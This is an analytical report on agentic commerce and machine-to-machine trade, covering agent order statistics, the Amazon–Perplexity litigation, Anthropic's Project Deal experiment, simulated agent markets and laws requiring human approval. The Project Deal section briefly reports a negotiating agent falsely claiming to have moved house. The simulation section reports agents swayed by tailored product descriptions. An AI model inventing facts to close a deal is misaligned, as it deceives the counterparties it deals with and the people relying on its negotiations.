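Forter, a company that screens online orders for fraud, recorded 197 times as many orders placed by AI agents on its network in Cyber Week 2026 as in the 2025 peak season, according to its report *Agentic BFCM* (2026). Much of the growth came from Muse, an agent that Meta introduced in September 2026. By the last week of November, Muse was placing 53% of these orders, while xAI's Grok placed 19% and ChatGPT 18%.

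A 197-fold rise means little without a starting level. Three sources give an idea of the agents' share of all sales. *美国黑五消费* (Huxiu, 2026) covers online transactions in general, while *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (Manic, 2026) counts Black Friday orders. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the payments company Stripe recorded $20 million in agent orders between Black Friday and Cyber Monday. Stripe processed $40 billion in total payments over the same days of 2025.

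| Source | Measure | Agents' share |
|---|---|---|
| Huxiu | Number of online transactions | 0.4% |
| Huxiu | Value of online transactions | 0.2% |
| Landymore | Value of payments through Stripe | about 0.05% |
| Manic | Number of Black Friday orders | about 0.016% (one in 6,150) |

The highest share by number is about 25 times the lowest. Huxiu's two figures are also inconsistent with each other. The average agent order on Forter's network was $218, compared with $98 for a direct purchase, and Huxiu cites nearly the same averages. If agents placed 0.4% of orders at more than twice the usual price, those orders should account for about 0.9% of the value, not 0.2%. At least one of the figures must come from a different sample or period. Stripe's share includes payments to software companies and other businesses as well as retailers.

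Better records may take a while. PYMNTS's *Retailers See AI Shoppers but Still Can’t Connect Visits to Sales* (2026) describes a shopper who discovers a new retailer by having an agent compare products, then completes the purchase elsewhere.

These figures include many purchases that a person approved, and none of them shows how many purchases agents completed alone. When Muse pays through Link, Stripe's digital wallet, the user approves each payment in the chat, according to FinWave Japan's *Stripeのデジタルウォレット「Link」、MetaのAI「Muse」の代理決済に対応* (2026). xAI's Grok Bot also asks before it sends a payment. Purchases approved this way are of the second degree, like the blender in the approved basket.

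Some products allow more autonomy. The app Allowance lets an agent buy from any website within limits the customer sets on price, merchant and time, according to Activant Capital's *Agentic Commerce* (2026). Nobody seems to have published a count of such purchases. If Huxiu's 0.4% is roughly right for all agent orders, the machine-to-machine share of online shopping is lower, probably much lower.

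### Checkout inside chat assistants

In September 2025, OpenAI began letting people buy products inside ChatGPT. According to Activant Capital, the company later cited a lack of flexibility and went back to helping users find products and sending them to retailers' sites to pay. As of June 2026, a similar feature from the AI search company Perplexity worked only for US customers at shops that used PayPal's checkout.

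ChatGPT still placed nearly a fifth of the agent orders that Forter saw in late November. Those orders go through a protocol, in which the shop gives the agent a separate checkout. Muse and Grok instead use the shop's ordinary web pages and fill in the forms as a person would. The share of agent orders that went through a protocol fell from 85% in the week of 7 September to 20% in the week of 23 November. But the total number of agent orders grew about 16-fold over the autumn, so the number of protocol orders probably still rose nearly fourfold.

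An agent that can use ordinary web pages can buy from a shop without the shop's cooperation. That removes one obstacle to machine buying, because thousands of small shops can sell to agents without changing anything. A shop that objects to agents has to find a way to keep them out.

### Amazon and Perplexity

Amazon has gone to court to block the Assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser, an optional feature that can shop on Amazon for its user. Amazon argued that Perplexity was accessing its computers without authorisation, in breach of the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and a similar California law. In March 2026 a district court issued a preliminary injunction that kept the Assistant out of Amazon accounts.

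The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals threw out the injunction on 4 August. Its reasoning depended on how the Assistant works, as Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, explains:

1. The browser on the shopper's own computer requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
2. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
3. Those servers send back instructions on where to click.
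4. The browser carries them out on the shopper's computer.

The judges held that the Assistant is a tool and that the shopper is the one who accesses Amazon's computers, because Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. Perplexity had compared the Assistant to a browser that fills in a customer's address at checkout, and Amazon replied that an agent does far more than display pages. The court didn't settle this dispute, because it found that sending instructions to a shopper's browser is not by itself entering Amazon's servers.

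Amazon asked the full court to reconsider and called Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. On 10 September the court left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case has gone back to the district court, where Amazon could still win because the appeal concerned only the preliminary injunction. An agent that visited Amazon from its maker's own servers might be treated differently.

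Amazon can also refuse agents without the hacking laws, by banning them in its terms of service and using software to detect and block them. In October it was still blocking outside agents, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026). The ruling might even help Amazon a little, because if the shopper is the one using the site, the shopper is presumably also the one breaking its terms, and few people would risk losing their Amazon account to save a few minutes.

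A dominant seller can greatly reduce the machine-to-machine share of a market by refusing software buyers. Suppose one store makes 40% of a country's online sales and accepts no software buyers. Agents would have to make about 83% of purchases at all other stores for machine-to-machine transactions to reach half of the market (0.5 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 0.83). If the dominant store let its own agent buy for shoppers, those purchases could count as machine-to-machine, just as ad auctions do when the advertising platform owns the bidding software.

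Smaller sellers have less freedom to refuse shopping agents. According to the *State of AI* page on agentic commerce, a retailer that allows agents may lose its direct relationship with customers, but one that resists them may lose the sale. Even Walmart has chosen to allow them, letting customers use Meta's Muse to find its Black Friday deals in November, according to PYMNTS's *Walmart Turns to Meta’s Muse to Power Black Friday* (2026).

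### Project Deal

A shop's software nearly always posts a price rather than bargaining. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested a market in which AI agents bargained over real goods for both buyers and sellers. It is one of the few documented cases of consumer trade that is machine-to-machine in the narrow sense.

In December 2025, Anthropic recruited 69 of its employees in San Francisco and gave each a budget of $100. Its model Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy, their prices and how they wanted their agent to bargain. Anthropic turned each interview into instructions for a personal agent. The agents then posted items, made offers and closed deals on Slack. No one could step in or approve a deal once the market opened.

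The agents made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items. The employees then brought in the goods and exchanged them. They rated the deals about 4 on average, on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, and 46% said they would pay for such a service.

Some results were odd. One agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already had. Another, told that it could buy itself a present for under $5, paid $3 for 19 ping-pong balls. A third, while arranging for a colleague to spend a day with a dog, falsely claimed to have just moved house. In a market of strangers, a seller's agent that invents facts about the goods could cause real losses.

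Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market in parallel, without telling participants which of the four would count. Two versions, including the real one, used only Claude Opus 4.5, its strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Across all four versions, the agents closed 782 deals at an average price of $20.05. Comparing prices for the same item, Anthropic estimated that an Opus seller earned $2.68 more than a Haiku seller and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer, with each gap more than a tenth of the average price. One seller's broken bicycle went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

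People with the weaker agent, Haiku, didn't seem to notice. They rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06, compared with 4.05 for people with Opus. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred what Opus got them and 11 preferred what Haiku got them. This comparison is weaker evidence than the fairness ratings, because 28 people are too few to rule out a real preference for Opus.

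Instructions to bargain hard had no significant effect on prices or on the chance of a sale. Instructions mattered a lot in the negotiation competition of February 2025, but all the agents there ran on the same model. Differences between models may matter more than instructions when both vary.

Project Deal shows that agents can complete this kind of trade, but the setting was unusually safe. The participants were coworkers who had volunteered, they were spending their employer's money, and they had no reason to fear stolen cards or empty parcels. Anthropic sells the models it tested, but it also published the unflattering results and said it would not recommend deploying agents this way.

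### Three simulated markets

Researchers have used simulations to test conditions that Project Deal left out, such as large numbers of competing businesses and attempts at manipulation. The broadest simulation is *Magentic Marketplace*, by Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft (2025). Customers' agents look for a Mexican restaurant or a building contractor that meets a list of requirements, such as free parking and empanadas on the menu. Businesses' agents answer questions, propose orders and take payment. All the customers and businesses are invented, so the researchers know which choice would have been best for each customer.

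The models included GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The best models came close to the ideal result when the search system showed them the right businesses, but did much worse as the number of options grew. Every model tended to accept the first proposal it received, so replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times as much advantage as offering better quality.

A bias of this size would push sellers to automate. A contractor who answers messages after work would lose jobs to one whose software replies in a second, even if the slower contractor did better work for less money. Customers' use of agents could therefore lead sellers to adopt software in markets where people still quote each price.

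*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun et al., 2025) had agents built on models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba bargain over the prices of real retail products, including electronics and cars. The buyer's agent had a budget and the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost. Weaker buying agents paid about 2% more than stronger ones. Anthropic notes that its own results on model strength are similar. The price gap in Project Deal was much larger as a percentage, perhaps because a second-hand bicycle has no list price to limit a weak negotiator's losses.

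The third simulation had an AI agent on only one side. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) tested agents running on models such as Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash by asking them to choose products in an imitation online shop. The researchers randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings and labels, so any change in what the agents bought had to come from those features. All the models favoured the top row of the page but preferred different columns. The agents avoided products marked as sponsored and favoured those the shop had endorsed. A seller could also win sales by making small changes to a product's description to suit the agents.

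All of these models are old by the standards of late 2026. Newer ones probably make fewer simple mistakes, such as overspending or taking the first offer, and agents now complete real purchases on ordinary websites every day. But better models won't necessarily close the price gap, because retailers can pay for the strongest model, while many shoppers will use a free one.

Meta hopes to cover the running costs of Muse, which is free to use, with fees on the purchases the agent completes, according to Landymore. A company paid this way earns nothing when the best advice is to wait for a sale or keep using an old blender.

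### Trust and routine purchases

Surveys suggest that few people want an agent to shop entirely by itself. A Mastercard report found that about one in ten would let an agent buy alone, close to the 6% in PYMNTS Intelligence's survey. If one shopper in ten delegated every purchase and all sellers accepted, about 10% of purchases would be machine-to-machine. The actual share would be lower, because even willing shoppers would make some decisions themselves.

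These surveys may understate how much people would delegate within limits. Someone who says no to an agent that "buys alone" may be thinking of a wrong flight or an emptied bank account, but might still let software reorder dishwasher tablets for up to $20. In October Walmart announced Agent Profiles, which let customers set spending limits or require approval before an agent completes a purchase (Cross, 2026, *AI Agents Payment Authority Pushed by Walmart and Banks*). A customer who sets a limit without requiring approval has moved from the second degree to the third.

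Routine purchases are the easiest to hand over to a software agent. The shopper has already chosen the brand, the price is low, and a mistake usually means an extra bottle of shampoo. The agent needs little more than the rule factories use to reorder cardboard boxes.

Huxiu argues the opposite. Buying tissues on Amazon takes a minute, so an agent saves almost no time, while choosing a $2,000 computer or planning a trip abroad can take hours. Orders so far partly support this. On Forter's network, agents spent an average of $509 per order on travel and $119 on food delivery. But 72% of agent orders over the autumn were for less than $200, so a minority of expensive purchases raises the average.

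Agents save shoppers the most time on complicated purchases, but shoppers also most want to check those purchases before paying. Expensive purchases may therefore account for much of the early use of agents while adding little to machine-to-machine trade. Cheap repeat purchases could add much more if shoppers find them tedious enough to set up an agent.

Saving money may be a better reason to let an agent shop than saving a minute. On Cyber Monday 2026, US online sales of personal hygiene products were 320% above their average October level, and sales of baby products were up 124%, according to Adobe. Many people evidently wait for a discount to stock up on things they need anyway. An agent can watch those prices all year and buy when one falls.

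Many people enjoy browsing, so some will not want agents to shop for them, however well the technology works. Bryan MacDonald, a marketing director whom Landymore quotes, says that shopping is "not really a problem to be solved". His point is more convincing for clothes than for bin bags. Ernie Tedeschi, Stripe's head of economic research, says that people who have tried agent buying seem to be coming back, and that the technology is only three months old. Stripe earns money from these payments, but a single holiday season is a short trial.

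Even if people readily delegate routine purchases, software would have to make a large majority of them to dominate online shopping. Suppose 60% of online orders are routine and shoppers make all the other purchases themselves. Software would then have to make more than 83% of the routine purchases to account for over half of all orders. Even at that point, it would account for less than half of spending if, as seems likely, routine orders were much cheaper than the rest.

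## Laws that require a human

A shopper who is happy to let an agent reorder dishwasher tablets may still have to approve the payment, at least in Europe, where banks must normally check that the account holder is behind it. Most other laws on automated deals ask less of people. They fall into four groups:

- Approval rules require a person to decide or confirm the individual deal.
- Access rules require a company to provide a person when a customer asks for one.
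- Supervision rules require people to watch over the software, but not to look at each deal.
- Validity rules make a contract binding even if no person saw it.

Only approval rules directly limit the two-sided share, because the other three kinds let a deal go through without anybody acting.

### Paying in Europe

The EU's current payment law, a 2015 directive known as PSD2, requires strong customer authentication when a customer accesses a payment account online or makes an electronic payment. They must prove their identity with at least two of three things: something they know (such as a password), something they have (such as a phone), and something they are (such as a fingerprint). For an online payment, the proof must also be linked to a specific amount and seller. This is a serious obstacle for agents, because a person can't authenticate a purchase before the agent has found the seller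 and price.

The law firm Ashurst thinks authentication is needed when an agent starts a payment for someone. An agent could in principle supply a password and a one-time code, but customers have a legal duty to keep them safe. Even adding a card to a digital wallet takes a deliberate step, and according to the EBA, the EU's banking regulator, unlocking the phone doesn't count as proof for this purpose unless the card issuer controls the lock.

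Suppose a woman in Lyon tells her agent to buy a certain kettle as soon as a shop sells it for €40. At 3 a.m. a shop cuts the price to €40.

1. The agent puts the kettle in the basket and enters her card details. Payment law doesn't require her approval for this step.
2. The shop's payment company asks her bank for €40 and may claim an exemption from authentication.
3. If no exemption applies, the bank sends a request to her phone that shows the amount and the shop's name. The payment waits for her answer.
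4. She is asleep, so the request expires. If she had confirmed it, the purchase would not have counted as machine-to-machine.

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) sets out the exemptions. The payments in the table's last row need no exemption because the authentication rule covers only payments that the payer starts.

| Route | What she must do beforehand | Does it cover the kettle? |
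|---|---|---|
| Low value | Nothing | No, the limit is €30 |
| Trusted seller | Put the shop on a list at her bank | Yes, if this shop is on the list |
| Recurring payment | Authenticate the first payment | No, it covers only repeat payments of the same amount to the same seller |
| Low risk | Nothing | Yes, if fraud rates are low and nothing looks unusual |
| Payment started by the seller | Give the shop permission to charge her | Only if the shop, not her agent, starts the payment |

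A cheaper kettle would qualify for the low-value exemption, but banks can stop exempting payments once those made since the owner last authenticated total more than €100 or number more than five. An agent could therefore make four €28 purchases in a row under the first limit, or six under the second, before its owner had to authenticate again.

The low-risk exemption is the most promising route for an agent that may buy from any shop. A payment company can use it for card payments of up to €100 if fraud accounts for no more than 0.13% of the value of such payments. But the company must also check each payment for abnormal spending, unusual information about the device or software, and an abnormal location. An agent that shops at 3 a.m. from a server in another country might look suspicious on all three counts until banks learn to recognise agents.

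Banks also have a financial reason to ask for approval even when the law doesn't require it. Under PSD2, a customer generally doesn't bear the loss from an unauthorised payment if the bank skipped authentication, and it is unclear when an agent's mistake makes a payment unauthorised. *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* (Ashfords, 2026) points out that agents turn a one-off instruction into an ongoing mandate, and that companies still need a better answer to what counts as consent.

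### Permission in advance

European law therefore doesn't forbid a purchase like the kettle. Osborne Clarke, another law firm, argues that the main issue is how a customer can validly delegate authority to an agent, not whether agents may pay. The Payment Services Regulation, the EU's planned replacement for much of PSD2, partly addresses this issue.

The April compromise text, published as the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), keeps strong customer authentication largely as it is. It confirms that a payment started by the seller needs no authentication if it happens "without any interaction or involvement of the payer". The customer has to authenticate when giving the seller permission to start such payments, if that permission is given online through a payment company.

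The text also extends advance permission to repeated bank transfers, even when the amounts vary. The customer and the seller agree on how often and how much the seller may request, and the customer authenticates once, when instructing the bank to pay these requests. For example, a coffee drinker could let a roaster collect up to €40 a month while an agent decided how many bags to order.

This would suit routine purchases from a familiar shop better than a search for the cheapest kettle. It is also uncertain how far an agent can use permissions meant for sellers. Grabowski and Costea (2026) conclude in *Selected European law challenges related to the use of artificial intelligence* that agent payments are not equivalent to payments started by the seller. If the agent's order counts as involvement by the payer, the permission may not cover the payment.

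The new regulation was close to adoption but not yet law in early November. *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026) reports that EU governments approved their position on 29 October by 27 votes to 0, and that the European Parliament still had to hold its second vote. Most of the rules will apply 21 months after the regulation enters into force. Clifford Chance's *Impact of PSD3* (2026) expected them to apply in the first half of 2028, but that would have required entry into force by the end of September 2026. Most of the rules can now apply no earlier than the second half of 2028. The provision on repeated bank transfers could apply sooner, because the compromise text allows them as soon as the regulation enters into force.

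Companies already have an easier route, because the 2018 rules exempt dedicated payment systems that are closed to consumers if regulators are satisfied that they are at least as secure as the rules otherwise require. A factory's purchasing software can therefore use such a system to pay for cardboard boxes without anyone confirming the payment on a phone.

The United States has no general equivalent of strong customer authentication, so an agent there could buy the kettle overnight if the bank's fraud software let the payment through.

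### Refusing medical care

Some US states require a person to make the decision when a health insurer refuses care on medical grounds. A California law in force since January 2025 lets insurers use AI to review requests for treatment, but only a licensed doctor or other qualified health professional may refuse, delay or reduce care on the ground that it isn't medically necessary. Arizona has had a similar requirement for medical refusals since July 2026.

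These laws allow software to approve requests. If an insurer approves 85% of requests, software could legally make all of those approvals. The laws therefore cap the share of prior authorisations that machines can handle on both sides, but they would prevent machine-to-machine dominance only if insurers refused at least half of all requests.

The cap also gives insurers an incentive to approve care, because an automated approval costs almost nothing to process, while a refusal takes a professional's time. The saving is small next to the price of an operation, however, so it is unlikely to change decisions about expensive care.

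### Whether approval becomes a formality

A person who has to approve hundreds of decisions may stop reading them. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the US insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 payment requests flagged by software over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report's account of its process. Shoppers have less reason to be careful than doctors, and many will confirm a €40 payment as automatically as they accept cookies.

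If people approve transactions by reflex, software has in effect made the decision, and a legal cap on machine-to-machine trade would be only nominal. This is a good reason not to treat approval as proof of human judgment. In a market where most approvals are reflexive, the two-sided share would understate how much people had left to software.

But requiring approval changes which deals are possible, even when the approval is careless. The kettle purchase fails if the buyer is asleep. A doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a case would be about 12 times too slow for an advertising auction, where bids are due within 100 milliseconds. Approval also gives a person a chance to stop an obvious mistake, such as buying a second identical snowboard. Purchases that wait for a person's approval should therefore stay out of the two-sided share, even if the person gives them little thought.

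European data protection authorities say that a company can't avoid the rules on automated decisions by having an employee routinely approve the decisions. The employee must have the authority and competence to change the result.

### A person on request

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision made solely by software if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as the refusal of a loan. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. When a company relies on the contract or consent exception, the person can ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result.

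In 2023 the EU's highest court held that a credit agency's automated score can itself be a "decision" under Article 22 of the GDPR if a lender relies heavily on it. Companies therefore can't avoid Article 22 simply by having one firm's software calculate the score and another firm's employee apply it.

Article 22 of the GDPR will seldom apply to small consumer purchases, since failing to buy a €40 kettle is hardly a significant effect. It also protects only individuals, so it has little bearing on business procurement. It matters more for credit and insurance, where customers can usually ask for a human review after software has decided. The law firm Freshfields (2026) says companies that rely on automated decisions should build systems that let people meaningfully challenge what an agent has decided. Such systems make automation more expensive, but software still makes the decision alone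 unless someone challenges it.

A newer EU directive covers financial contracts that consumers make at a distance, including online. From June 2026, a company that uses a chatbot or similar tool for these contracts must provide a person if the consumer asks for one before signing or, in justified cases, afterwards. It doesn't have to provide one otherwise.

Customer-service laws such as California's work in much the same way. Spain passed one in December 2025 that bars large companies from relying only on automated service and gives them a year to adapt. A US Senate bill introduced in 2025 would require companies to tell callers when they are talking to AI and, on request, to transfer them to a person in the United States. The EU's payment reform includes a right to human support, according to Binar's company blog.

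These rights could reduce the two-sided share in a way their drafters probably didn't intend. An agent that fails to get a refund from a company's chatbot can ask for an employee on its owner's behalf. If the company has to agree, a person decides for the company and the settlement is no longer machine-to-machine. Embarrassment wouldn't stop an agent from asking every time, so companies may start to dispute whether the right also covers a customer's software. Requests that the company's software grants at once would not be affected.

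### Supervising the software

Financial regulators in Europe and the United States require firms to control their trading programs. Since 2018, Article 17 of MiFID II, the EU's main law on financial markets, has required firms that trade by algorithm to test their systems, set limits on orders, keep detailed records and be able to cancel all outstanding orders at once. Staff must monitor trading as it happens and receive alerts within five seconds of a problem. A trading program can complete thousands of deals in that time, so the monitors' job is to stop malfunctions rather than approve trades.

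The US market-access rule, which the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2010, makes brokers responsible for orders that reach an exchange through them. Their controls must block an order before it goes out if it exceeds a credit limit or looks like a mistake. These controls have to be automatic, because a person couldn't check every order in time. People are still responsible for how the software works, and the broker's chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply with the rule.

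Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that build "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes judging whether someone is creditworthy and setting prices for life and health insurance. The requirement was due to apply from August 2026, but amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025 postponed it to December 2027 for the listed uses.

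The date when the EU AI Act's high-risk rules take effect matters little for shopping agents. Grabowski and Costea say that typical agent payments are not on the Act's high-risk list and argue that the EU should add them. Even if it did, Article 14 would require that a person be able to oversee and stop the agent, not that a person approve each purchase.

### The fate of Regulation AT

The US futures regulator, the CFTC, tried to go further in markets that were already largely automated. It proposed Regulation Automated Trading (Regulation AT) after the flash crash and a coding error that cost the trading firm Knight Capital $460 million in 45 minutes in August 2012, according to Faegre Drinker's *CFTC Withdraws Regulation AT and Proposes New Electronic Trading Risk Principles*.

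The first version, from December 2015, would have required controls on automated orders at three levels: the trading firm, its broker and the exchange. It would also have required some trading firms to register with the CFTC for the first time. Firms would have had to keep the source code of their trading programs available for the regulator to inspect without a subpoena. The trading firms regarded that code as a trade secret, and the proposal met strong opposition.

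In its revised proposal, the CFTC (2016) cut the three levels of control to two and added a minimum trading volume, which reduced the number of firms covered to about 120. Some critics had estimated that the first version would force thousands to register. To see source code, the CFTC would now need a subpoena or a special request approved by the commissioners. The industry still objected that the rules were too detailed, that the controls overlapped and that the costs outweighed the benefits.

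The commissioners voted three to two to withdraw Regulation AT on 25 June 2020, according to FIA's *CFTC withdraws Reg AT, advances supplemental electronic trading proposal* (2020). In the withdrawal notice, *Regulation Automated Trading* (2020), the CFTC also specifically rejected the registration of more kinds of trading firm, access to source code without a subpoena, and detailed requirements for risk controls. On the same day, the commissioners proposed three broad principles requiring exchanges to guard against disruptions from electronic trading, which they adopted that December.

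Neither version of the proposed Regulation AT would have required a person to approve a trade. While the proposal was pending, the machine-to-machine share of trading in the S&P 500 futures contract kept rising. The rules might not have slowed that rise, since most of their burden would have fallen on how firms built and checked their programs.

Governments have regulated markets that machines already run. Germany has required high-frequency traders to have a licence since 2013, and the EU adopted many of the controls that the CFTC gave up. Opposition from a well-organised industry and a change in the commission's membership are enough to explain why the CFTC gave them up. But none of these regulators tried to put a person back into each trade, which by the time they acted would have meant shutting down much of the market.

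### Contracts that no person has read

Contract law has long accepted deals between machines. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law for US states, lets two electronic agents form a contract even if no individual knew of their actions or reviewed the terms, so a supplier can't refuse to honor an order just because nobody at the company read it. Every state except New York has enacted the act, and New York has its own law on electronic signatures and records.

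UNCITRAL's 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting sets out the same principle for countries that choose to enact it. It also has an optional rule that if a system does something its owner could not reasonably have expected, and the other side knew or should have known this, the other side can't rely on the result. Under this rule, a seller whose software accepts $900 from an agent for a phone worth $500 might have to give the money back if the error was obvious.

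The American text protects people less in that situation. It lets an individual undo some mistakes they make while dealing with someone else's machine, such as typing 100 instead of 10, if the machine offered no chance to correct them. When the buyer's own agent makes the mistake, the buyer probably has to rely on ordinary contract law.

A valid contract still needs two willing parties, and these laws don't oblige a shop to sell to software. Amazon, for example, has tried to keep out Perplexity's shopping assistant.

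### The effect on each market

| Market | Main legal requirement | Effect on the two-sided share |
|---|---|---|
| Currencies, futures and shares | Supervision of trading programs | Leaves it alone |
| Advertising auctions | No approval of individual sales | Leaves it alone |
| Paid API calls | Authentication for some European payments | Slows it in Europe, leaves it alone elsewhere |
| Freight booking | No approval of individual loads | Leaves it alone |
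| Private procurement | Authentication, with an exemption for secure company systems | Mostly leaves it alone |
| Public procurement | Officials answer for contract awards | Caps it for large contracts, slows it for small ones |
| Customer service | A person on request | Slows it slightly |
| Medical prior authorisation | Professionals make medical refusals in some states | Caps it at the share approved |
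| Online shopping in the EU | Authentication, with exemptions | Slows it, and caps it where no exemption applies |
| Online shopping in the US | No general approval rule | Leaves it alone |

For API calls in Europe, the effect depends on whether the bank counts the amount spent or the number of payments. At one cent a call, an agent could make about 10,000 calls before it reached the €100 limit for low-value payments, but only six if the bank counted payments. Payments from a wallet that the agent's owner controls directly may not need strong customer authentication, because that duty falls on payment companies and such a wallet may not involve one.

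Public bodies face stricter rules than private companies because they spend public money. In the United States, only a contracting officer, a person with written authority, can sign a federal contract. EU law requires public buyers to record why they chose the winner of a large contract. But neither rule requires an official to review every purchase. After an initial evaluation, EU buyers can use electronic auctions that rank bids by formula. The US Defense Logistics Agency has for years let software award small orders for spare parts when a quote meets conditions that officials set in advance. Software can therefore take over much routine ordering, while officials still decide the contracts that account for most of the spending.

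In European online shopping, the share of orders that can go through without authentication limits the share that agents can make by themselves. If exemptions and advance permissions covered 70% of orders, agents would have to make more than 71% of those orders by themselves for machine-to-machine purchases to exceed half of the market (0.5 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 0.71). If exemptions and permissions covered less than half of orders, machine-to-machine purchases could not become the majority, however many shoppers wanted to use agents.

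## What the markets have in common and how fast automation spread

The law only partly explains why some markets are ahead of others. No general US law requires a person to approve a truckload or an online purchase, yet people still make most of those deals. The table compares the three records of past automation with the five candidate markets. Financial trading here means currencies and futures, and freight means truckloads at spot rates. The table includes web traffic for comparison, although most page requests are free.

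| | Standard goods | Value of speed | Typical deal | Ease of reversal | Buyers and sellers | Shared electronic venue | Legal need for a human | Side behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial trading | Yes | Milliseconds | $1 million or more on EBS | Final, but easy to resell | Many of both | Yes | No | Neither |
| Advertising auctions | No, but a standard description | 100 milliseconds | About a cent | Final, but a tiny loss | Many of both | Yes | No | Neither |
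| Web page requests | Standard format | Seconds | Free | Nothing to reverse | Many of both | The web itself | No | Visitors |
| Paid API calls | Mostly | Seconds | Under 10 cents | Final, but a tiny loss | Few active ones | Partly | Some European payments | Buyers |
| Freight | No | Hours | Hundreds or thousands of dollars | Hard after pickup | Brokers and many small carriers | Load boards, mostly for advertising | No | Carriers |
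| Procurement | Reorders yes, contracts often not | Days | From a box order to a large contract | Easy for reorders | Large buyers with many small suppliers | Mostly links between pairs of companies | Large public contracts | Suppliers, in negotiations |
| Customer service | No | Minutes | Tens or hundreds of dollars | Usually easy | One company and many customers | No | On request | Customers |
| Online shopping | Mostly | Low outside sales | About $100 | Easy, by returning goods | Many shops and millions of shoppers | No | Many EU payments | Shoppers |

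### What separates the markets that tipped

Machine-to-machine deals already make up more than half of trading in many financial markets and of display advertising sales. Both have shared venues where any program can deal with any other, and faster programs earn more.

Fast programs also made manual trading worse. On the currency platform EBS, some manual traders complained that prices vanished before they could accept them. EBS responded in June 2009 by requiring every offer to stay open for at least 250 milliseconds, according to *The evolution of price discovery in an electronic market* (Chaboud, Hjalmarsson and Zikes, 2020). In 2014 it began to delay incoming orders by a random interval of a few milliseconds, which reduced the advantage of the fastest programs. Manual trading kept shrinking anyway. Most shoppers face no such pressure to automate, because one person's use of an agent doesn't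 make it harder for others to buy shampoo themselves.

Deal size matters less than one might expect, since machines came to dominate both currency trading, where deals run into the millions, and online advertising, where they are worth cents. The goods don't have to be standard either. Every ad view is different, but a standard bid request describes it well enough for a program to price it. Neither market lets a buyer cancel, but a trader can resell euros within seconds, and an advertiser who buys a worthless view loses about a cent. Keeping the loss from a mistake small seems to matter more than a right to reverse the deal. In freight, a mistake can mean losing the whole load to a thief.

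Some markets don't fit the pattern. Corn futures have standard contracts, a shared venue and fast trading, yet programs were on both sides of only 29% of their volume in 2016–18. Orders for car parts have no shared venue and little need for speed, but may already be mostly machine-to-machine, because a carmaker and its supplier trade for long enough to justify linking their systems. Paid API calls have nearly every helpful feature but still attract little money, since ordinary contracts serve most buyers well. The table compares only a few markets on many features, so it can suggest causes but not prove them.

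In freight, procurement, customer service and shopping, the side that is behind in automation is mostly individuals or small firms. Small advertisers were once in a similar position, but they didn't have to build their own bidding programs because they could rent them or use the ones that advertising platforms supplied. Drivers and shoppers could catch up the same way.

### Turning shares into speeds

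New methods often spread along an S-shaped curve. On the simplest version, the logistic curve, the share grows slowly at first, fastest at one half, and slowly again near the top. A rise of five percentage points is therefore a much bigger change at 5% than at 50%. Log-odds correct for this. If *p* is the share, its log-odds are

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

Log-odds are zero when the share is 50%, negative below that and positive above it. On a logistic curve they rise by the same amount every year, and that amount measures how fast the share grows. *The Dynamics of Energy Systems and the Logistic Substitution Model* (Marchetti, Nakicenovic and colleagues, 1978) covers about 300 cases of energy sources competing for a market. Worldwide, a new source took about 100 years to grow from 1% to 50%, so its log-odds rose by about 0.05 a year.

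Automation spread much faster in advertising. Programmatic ads made up 67.0% of US display spending in 2016, by eMarketer's estimate, which gives odds of 2.03 (0.67/0.33) and log-odds of 0.71. By 2020 the share was 84.5% and the log-odds were 1.70, a rise of about 0.25 a year.

The log-odds rose even faster at the start. MarTech's *U.S. Programmatic Ad Spend To Top $10 Billion In 2014* (2014) reports eMarketer's first estimate of the share, 45%, which has log-odds of −0.20. The log-odds therefore rose by about 0.45 a year from 2014 to 2016, compared with only 0.15 a year from 2020 to 2025, when the share reached about 92%.

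The slowdown may have occurred because some advertising will never become programmatic. If the ceiling is 95%, replacing 1 − *p* with 0.95 − *p* gives yearly rises of 0.49, 0.30 and 0.27, which removes most of the slowdown after 2016. Another possible explanation is that the logistic curve is the wrong shape. A logistic curve is symmetric, but Wagenvoort (2026) compiled 120 histories of technologies in *A brief exploration of S-curves* and found that their growth was systematically asymmetric.

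Wagenvoort also found that standard methods tend to underestimate the ceiling, and can do so even when 30% of the curve is visible. Any estimate of the ceiling for a market where machines make 1% of the deals is therefore mostly guesswork.

### How far the two-sided share lags

The currency records give both the one-sided and two-sided shares of euro-dollar volume on EBS, so the two can be compared on the same platform.

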